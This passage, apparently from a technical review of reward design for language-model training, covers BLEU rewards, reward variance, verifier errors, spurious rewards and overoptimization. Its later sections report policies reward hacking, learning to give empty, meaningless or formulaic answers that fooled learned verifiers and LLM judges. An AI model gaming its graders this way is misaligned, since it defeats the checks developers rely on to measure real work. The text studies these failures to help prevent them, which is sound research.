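The supervised fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. With as many updates as GRPO, fine-tuning matched BLEU on Llama and beat it on both Qwen models, without using any scorer. BLEU is only one of several ways a developer who already has good references can train a model on them.

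The reference also needs to suit the formula. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the Chatbot Arena answers, so they contained many sequences that neither answer could match. Training with them left the larger Qwen model at 34.6, about where it started. The 512-token limit on answers during training probably made the problem worse, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens. Training with references from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave a score of 41.9, almost as good as the 42.4 with Claude's. Across the five models that wrote references, agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.34 with the trained policy's score, far too weak to mean much with so few cases.

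Jiang and colleagues used the references more selectively. A language model listed the points an answer should cover and picked a few keywords for each from the reference. A program then scored content by checking whether the answer contained these keywords in the same order, and other small programs scored style by checking properties such as length and formatting. The larger Qwen model reached 39.8 when trained on the equal-weight average of the two scores, ahead of training with BLEU or the reward model. The scoring during training was still simple, but a language model had decided beforehand what to measure.

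Word overlap should work best where good answers use similar words. Radiologists describe the same findings in fairly standard phrases, and *REVA-PO* (2026) reports that training on BLEU improved the clinical accuracy of chest X-ray reports. Before training, BLEU and a clinical score agreed 75.6 percent of the time on whether a report was better or worse than the average for its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) found that adding BLEU to a reward for similar meaning worsened Tibetan–Chinese translation, where many wordings can express the same meaning.

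A similarity reward still depends on the reference answer when a language model judges the similarity. *ARES* (2026) used a judge to compare each answer with a single reference. This reward gave the best result on a medical benchmark but was unstable across the seven benchmarks. A good answer may differ from the reference in content as well as wording, and a similarity reward gives no credit for improving on the reference.

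BLEU is much faster to compute than a reward model's score. Its fastest version took less than 0.001 seconds per answer, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the smaller reward model. But BLEU requires a reference answer for every training prompt. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 to have commercial models write references for all 50,000 prompts. Human comparisons would cost far more, but the commercial models had already been trained on human feedback, so using BLEU this way still depends on earlier preference training.

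### Longer training

Chang and colleagues trained for one pass over 5,000 prompts, or 1,250 updates. They did not test much longer training, larger models or a wide range of settings. Their results show that BLEU can improve a policy at low optimization pressure, but not how much further a developer could optimize against BLEU before the gains stop.

Even early updates changed the policies' phrasing in ways the rewards did not obviously encourage. The larger Qwen policy trained on BLEU began 27 percent of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1 percent of the references used the word. The policy trained on the reward model began 35 percent of its answers with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency that Qwen already had.

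A policy trained longer on BLEU might develop a more serious fault, learning to predict the reference's wording at the expense of getting the facts right. It cannot see the reference for a new prompt, but it can learn which phrases references tend to contain. As the Paris example shows, a familiar sentence with the wrong city can score higher than a correct sentence in an unusual order. The factuality results show no sign of this fault after 1,250 updates, but much longer training is untested.

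## Why a more accurate scorer can train a worse model

A scorer can agree with people more often without training a better policy. The average of BLEU and a reward model is one example. Pairwise accuracy measures only which of two responses scores higher, but the size of the gap between scores affects how fast a policy learns. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some only slow training while others push the policy toward worse responses.

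### The gap between good and bad answers

Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C and D from worst to best. One scorer gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It orders all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100 percent. A cruder scorer gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1. It ties A with B and C with D, and because ties count as mistakes, its accuracy is 67 percent.

These scorers differ in what Razin and colleagues call reward variance, the variance of the rewards over a policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers. If the policy gives each of the four answers equally often, the variance is 0.000125 under the accurate scorer and 0.25 under the crude one, which is 2,000 times as large.

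In the simplest form of training, the push on an answer is its probability times its reward minus the average reward, that is, probability × (reward − average). The push toward D, the best answer, is 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, under the accurate scorer and 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, under the crude one. The accurate scorer distinguishes C from D, but its push toward D is 33 times weaker.

The paper proves that low variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

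(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This limit applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the scorer's own reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 2,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of about 13. When variance is low, the gradient that drives training is small, and the proof shows it cannot grow quickly. The theorem assumes very small steps and exact gradients, while real training estimates its gradients from samples.

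A second theorem compares two extreme scorers. One ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The other gives one good answer a high reward and gets the order of all the others wrong. With N possible answers, only N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs include the good one, so this scorer's accuracy is at most 2/N, or 0.2 percent for 1,000 answers. Yet the time it takes to improve the policy is roughly inversely proportional to the good answer's starting probability, while the perfectly accurate scorer can take arbitrarily long. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

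Accuracy does no harm in itself. At almost any level of accuracy, some scorers train a policy quickly and others slowly. If a developer uses the scorer only to pick the best of several answers, the size of the gaps between their scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice.

### What normalization changes

GRPO's normalization removes much of the difference in this example. The accurate scorer's advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the crude scorer's become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The two training signals are now about equally strong, and the accurate scorer ranks the responses better.

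But normalization also magnifies noise. If an irrelevant detail of phrasing shifts either scorer's reward by 0.01, normalization turns that into a shift of about 0.89 under the accurate scorer, enough to change the order of neighboring answers, and only 0.02 under the crude one. Razin and colleagues also warn that scaling up rewards magnifies the noise from sampling. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change their results.

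Normalization cannot help when all the sampled answers get the same score. The variance of an answer checker's rewards is q(1 − q), where q is the policy's chance of answering correctly. The variance is 0.25 when q is one half, but about 0.01 when q is 1 percent, where 92 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. The same checker can therefore train a strong policy well but a weak one poorly, and a less accurate scorer that gives partial credit might help the weak policy more. A third theorem shows more generally that different starting policies can need different scorers.

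### Accuracy and variance in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on its choices, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order, and put all the scorers on a common scale.

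| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each scorer. The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed-gap scorer than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

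After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of scorers, and the negative correlation depends partly on the scorer built to be accurate and slow.

The table also shows how a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers is the most accurate of the five on the answers it has to score during the policy's training, but the least accurate on other models' answers, which are what benchmarks usually contain.

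In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own reward the most, but without a matching increase in the true reward. The experiment included GRPO runs, and the researchers report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

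Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, had already observed that moderately accurate reward models could train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to write relevant, factual and complete answers. Their evidence is weaker for two reasons. The reward models that scored the results were right only 70 to 78 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also picked out the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length. If more of the reward models were moderately accurate than highly accurate, the best result would be more likely to come from a moderately accurate one by chance alone.

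Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against reward models that were 85, 75 and 65 percent accurate. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 open-ended questions. Training against the 85 percent model gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over training against the 75 percent model, but a much larger one over training against the 65 percent model.

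### When errors are random

A scorer that returns only 1 or 0 can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Let p be the share of wrong answers it accepts and n the share of correct answers it rejects. If these rates do not depend on anything else about the answer, a correct answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. The gap between them is

J = 1 − p − n

J is the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. A perfect checker has a gap of 1, so errors multiply the learning signal by J. Suppose a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones, so J is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If half the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.4. Correct answers earn 0.3 more than this on average, and wrong ones earn 0.3 less. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5.

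J is also related to pairwise accuracy. Given one correct and one wrong answer, this checker scores the correct one higher 63 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9) and the wrong one higher 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.1). Otherwise the two tie. J is the difference between those percentages, 0.6.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can weaken the signal further. If only 10 percent of the policy's answers are correct, this checker's errors raise that standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.37, so the signal falls to 49 percent of its normal strength instead of 60 percent.

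*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses J to compare the effects of random errors. When J is positive, the policy should still improve, but more slowly. At 0 it should drift in no particular direction, and below 0 it should get worse. Coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, which the review covers, generally fit this pattern, but false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. GRPO's normalization would produce such a difference on hard prompts, where false positives affect many more answers than false negatives do and increase the standard deviation more.

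Lv and colleagues tested how much random error a policy can tolerate. They trained the Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40 percent of the problems reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model still improved from about 5 percent to a best score of 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With clean rewards, its best score was 75.9 percent. With half the problems reversed, J is 0, and training collapsed.

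The policy can learn from such poor rewards because 60 percent of questions push it in the right direction and 40 percent in the wrong one, so over enough questions the errors largely cancel out. But other experiments found larger losses. In the same setting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions reversed, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, which gave slower learners less chance to catch up.

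Wrong answer keys are a harder test because their errors match the model's own mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in its training data with the model's most common wrong answer to each question. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they learned the wrong answers.

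In a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The researchers also found that 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Experiments with wrong keys may therefore give the model more useful information than intended, which makes training look more robust to errors than it is.

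### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

J describes errors that occur at random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Systematic errors are the only kind a policy can learn to cause.

Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and 1 percent of the policy's wrong answers contain it. The checker's J starts at 0.99, but those wrong answers earn full reward every time, so training makes the phrase more common. If half the wrong answers eventually contain it, J falls to 0.50, even though the checker hasn't changed. If the checker instead accepted a random 1 percent of wrong answers, J would stay at 0.99.

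Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce a scorer's error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger tend to lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. But false positives that it can trigger have stopped progress or caused collapse, and experiments with planted triggers confirm this.

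J can therefore rank verifiers only if their errors are of the same kind. The review reports that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. The rule-based checker is better on both counts, and if the language model's false positives follow a pattern the policy can learn, even 0.50 overstates how useful the language model will be.

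A verifier's measured accuracy is only a rough guide to how well it trains a policy. Among the studies in the review, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. However, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a checklist judge trained better policies than specialized reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench.

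Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. This seriously limits the evidence, because Qwen models can improve even when the rewards contain no information.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by more than 15 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, the published version reports a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

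Random rewards have a J of 0, so they should give training no direction. Shao and colleagues suspected that the direction came from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 percent, the bounds for a token with a probability of 0.85 are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping can limit this token's fall but not its rise. Over many random updates, likely tokens become likelier. This would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which suits these problems.

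Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. When they gave it the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

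They also found that Qwen scored much lower on MATH-500 when they put the problems in its official chat template. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the template.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of memorization inside Qwen. After training with spurious rewards, the model became more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced the recall of memorized answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the gains on contaminated benchmarks by adjusting neurons there.

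Memorization explains Qwen's results on MATH-500 well, but random rewards have also helped on problems that models had probably not memorized. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effect depends on whether a model is already good at the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The paper found no sign of contamination in two sets of logic puzzles that both its models were already good at. The table shows percent accuracy on one of these sets, Operation, and on two tests where the models were weaker.

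| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Correct rewards did best in every row. Some of the gain on Operation may come from formatting, since rewarding Qwen only for using the right format raised its score to 37.2.

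Another explanation, from Peter Chen and colleagues, is that a strong model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They argue that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether answer quality alone could explain the results. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialized data had begun. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the model being trained.

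Mao and colleagues tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorized answers are also an unlikely explanation. In their main experiments, the earlier version gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but 4.3 from random ones. The later version gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve the math problem, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 percent. The model could not have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions, so training must have made it better at using abilities it already had. How this happens is still unclear, and the effect was erratic. Across twelve later versions of the model, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to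 +26.8 points.

### Comparing a crude scorer with chance

If a developer trains a Qwen model with a crude scorer and the model's MATH-500 score rises by 15 points, the scorer may have contributed nothing. To credit the scorer, the developer needs to show that it does better than random rewards with the same model, prompts and settings. BLEU did so on instruction following. The developer also needs to use test questions the model cannot have memorized.

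A keyword reward from Lv and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. They listed 40 phrases that often appear in good reasoning, such as "First I need to," and gave 0.025 points for each one in an answer, up to a total of 1. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, but training with it raised their Qwen model to a peak of 70.2 percent on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 percent reached with correct rewards. Later the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its accuracy fell.

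The runs with rewards reversed on half the questions were roughly a random control, and they collapsed. The phrases therefore seem to have provided a useful signal, as did the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions. But the rise from 5 to 70 percent exaggerates how much the model learned. *Mirage or Method?* measured a starting accuracy of 40.8 percent for the same model with a different setup, so the model could already solve many of the problems it failed in Lv and colleagues' format. The benchmark was also contaminated, since the model could complete 21 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60 percent of their text.

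One control run with random rewards may not be enough. Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 26.8 points, but most of it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. A developer who tried random rewards only once on that model would have had about an even chance of concluding that they did little.

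## How learned reward models and LLM judges fail under training

A learned reward model usually predicts people's choices better than a length count or BLEU does. But training searches for the answers with the highest scores rather than testing how well the reward model ranks typical ones, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A longer search turns up more overrated answers. Researchers call the result overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls.

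### Selecting for the scorer's mistakes

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The winner among 16 answers will on average score 2.5 points above the mean, but only half of that is quality, because quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores. With 1,000 answers, the winner will on average score 4.6 points above the mean, and its quality will be 2.3 points above. Quality keeps improving as N grows, so errors of this kind are no reason to stop increasing N.

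Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are worthless, with a quality of 0. The reward model scores all of them correctly except the 1 percent that are empty apologies, which are worthless but get a score of 2. It still ranks a random good answer above a random worthless one 98 percent of the time.

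The highest-scoring of N answers is good only if none of them is an apology and at least one is good. This happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N, which is also the average quality of the winner.

| Answers sampled (N) | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
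| 256 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at about six answers and then collapses, but the score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the largest N.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, and training collapsed. Reinforcement learning makes such an error worse than best-of-N does, because even if only 1 percent of the policy's responses contained apologies at first, training would raise that share.

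### The curves from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

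The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point:

best-of-N: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

A higher α means faster improvement early on, and a higher β means an earlier decline. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

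Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A policy can therefore go a fair amount past the peak and still be better than it was before training.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so their peaks were higher and came later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

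Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. Ordinary noise, as in the example with normal errors, lowers α. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

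The experiment leaves out failures caused by wrong labels. The gold model defined quality, so the curves show only how a proxy departs from its labels. Real annotators make mistakes, so their labels can also differ from what people want, and a policy can exploit those mistakes as well.

### The revision of 2026

The 2022 study found a clear formula for the size of the reward model but not for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to as many as 1,000 prompts. For each, they then found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. If M is the number of comparisons,

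highest gold gain = a + b × √(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gain. A formula in which the gain grew in proportion to M explained only 57.1 percent. One using log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and the data for the smallest proxy could not separate the two. For the larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better when the labels contained no noise. The formula also worked well when about a third of the labels were wrong.

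√(log M) grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the formula held that far.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on what any policy could gain, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. The limit holds because a policy can't do better, on average, than pick the best of the answers it has information about. M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m random answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average.

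Developers can use the amount of comparison data to judge how much optimization pressure, K, to apply. If K is much smaller than the natural logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, and if K is much larger, the extra pressure selects only for errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm by only 2.3, which in best-of-N corresponds to sampling about ten times as many answers.

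The evidence is limited because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a policy. Quality was also skewed rather than normally distributed in the four prompts they examined, although the formula still fit.

Together, the two studies indicate that more data and larger reward models delay overoptimization but do not eliminate it. β falls as the proxy grows, but Gao and colleagues found no size at which it reached zero. All three newer proxies followed the same slow curve as the data increased.

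Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on people's choices. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the first pass over the data ends.

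### Rule checkers against model verifiers

These studies compare learned reward models with one another. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compares learned scorers with rule-based ones on mathematics, where both can judge the same answers against the same answer key.

The first test measured verifiers' accuracy on a fixed set of 8,000 answers, which GPT-4o had labeled correct or incorrect. Two people who checked 1,000 of the labels, including some on science questions, nearly always agreed with GPT-4o. When a rule checker accepted an answer written by a strong model, the answer was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But the simplest of the three rule checkers, which mainly compares strings, accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, accepted 92 to 93 percent. In one rejected answer, the policy gave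 an angle as 45°, while the answer key had the equivalent π/4.

Rule checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three checkers accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so Huang and colleagues built hybrid verifiers in which a rule checker judges every answer first and a language model reviews only the rejected ones. The model can accept a rejected answer, rightly or wrongly, but it cannot reject one that the rules accepted. On one dataset, adding an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.5 to 96.8 percent, but lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct from 99.5 to 98.6 percent.

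The researchers also fine-tuned this small model on about 20,000 examples of verification. Among answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68 to 73 percent. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against each verifier. The table gives each run's best result, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks for the first two datasets and measured on a set of difficult science questions for the third.

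| Training problems | Before training | Rules alone | Rules, then off-the-shelf model | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then the researchers' fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | not given | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | not given | 45.0 | 35.9 |

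On DeepscaleR, the off-the-shelf model improved on the rules by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. The fine-tuned model improved on them by only 0.6 points, although it was the better classifier. On the other two datasets, the fine-tuned model did worse than the rules alone, and on science the policy scored slightly lower after training than before.

Reward hacking explains the difference. Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. For about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards matched GPT-4o's grades. Then the rewards surged while the grades fell steeply, because the policy had learned to give nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The table shows little of this damage because it gives each run's best result.

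### Why the better classifier was less robust

A verifier's accuracy is usually measured on answers from models that were trying to solve the problems. If one in 10,000 of those answers is meaningless, a verifier that accepts every meaningless answer loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little to notice. Fine-tuning a verifier on real attempts also teaches it little about answers that are not attempts. As with other verifier errors, a policy can learn to trigger this one, so a rare mistake becomes common during training.

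To test how easily verifiers can be fooled, Huang and colleagues gave them empty, meaningless or misleading answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning made the small verifier easier to fool with five of the six types of answer they highlight. For one of those five, the share it accepted rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent.

The verifier's format also mattered. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a misleading answer can influence the reasoning and, through it, the verdict. The three-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a discriminative verifier that gives its verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1 percent of any highlighted type. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on verdicts alone also teaches a model to ignore superficial features of the text.

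xVerify was then used in a hybrid verifier for training on DeepscaleR. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, and the policy was still improving on a competition benchmark near the end. This is the best evidence that a learned verifier can withstand training, though it comes from a single run.

The case against fine-tuned or generative verifiers is less clear. General-verifier is both fine-tuned and generative, and it was also easy to fool in the test, but it trained better policies than the rules did on all three datasets. The off-the-shelf model accepted about a fifth of the meaningless answers but showed no hacking during training. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to find the model's flaws. If so, a stronger policy might find them. Their two small verifiers also used different prompts, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the results differed.

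Fine-tuning the model risked collapse and improved the hybrid by only half a percentage point. On DeepscaleR, where the rules alone accepted most of the correct answers, the hybrid recognized 97.3 percent of correct answers with the fine-tuned model and 96.8 percent with the off-the-shelf one.

### When judges accept empty answers

LLM judges have the same weakness, and often no rule checker screens the answers before they reach the judge. Gupta and Joshi review several studies in which judges, including large commercial models, approved answers that were empty or consisted of a stock phrase. Larger judges did not reliably make this mistake less often.

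Some policies learned on their own to earn reward from a judge without solving the problem. In one study, five of ten training runs against a judge that answered only yes or no collapsed, mostly to empty answers. In another, about 94 percent of the policy's answers became the same formulaic opening with no solution after it. The judges in these runs could reward such answers even though they had access to reference answers.

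Further training can make a judge harder to exploit. In the study with the ten runs, researchers trained the judge to reject the answers it had wrongly accepted, which prevented every collapse of this type. But when they searched again, they found new answers that the retrained judge wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

Reward models that grade each step of a solution also fail this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose reward rose during training, but 43 percent of the increase disappeared when researchers reworded its answers without changing the reasoning. In another experiment, a small policy's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71 to 31 percent when a step-by-step reward model judged whole solutions.

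### Biases that developers can and cannot remove

If a policy exploits specific biases, a developer could try to find and remove them before training. Fein and colleagues tried this on the five reward models whose length bias they had measured on mathematics problems. Their method has three steps:

1. They collect pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as a direct answer and the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front.
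2. They average the reward model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, over each group of answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p.
3. For every new answer with representation h, they subtract the part that lies along this direction: h − (p · h) × p.

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the subtraction has the same effect as removing the weights' component along p. The subtraction needs few examples and no retraining.

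This worked well for length. Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to each math problem. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

Expressions of doubt were a larger problem. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt, and they often gave correct answers lower scores for hedging. Removing the direction reduced this bias in every model. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers when they could identify the correct answer and hedged answers when they could not.

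The method also reduced bias toward answers in certain list positions, but in only three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 percent with no corrections to 69.3 percent with all of them.

The strength of the correction has to be chosen carefully. When Fein and colleagues removed reward models' preference for stated confidence, the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model. It fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, because that model's preference had contained useful information.

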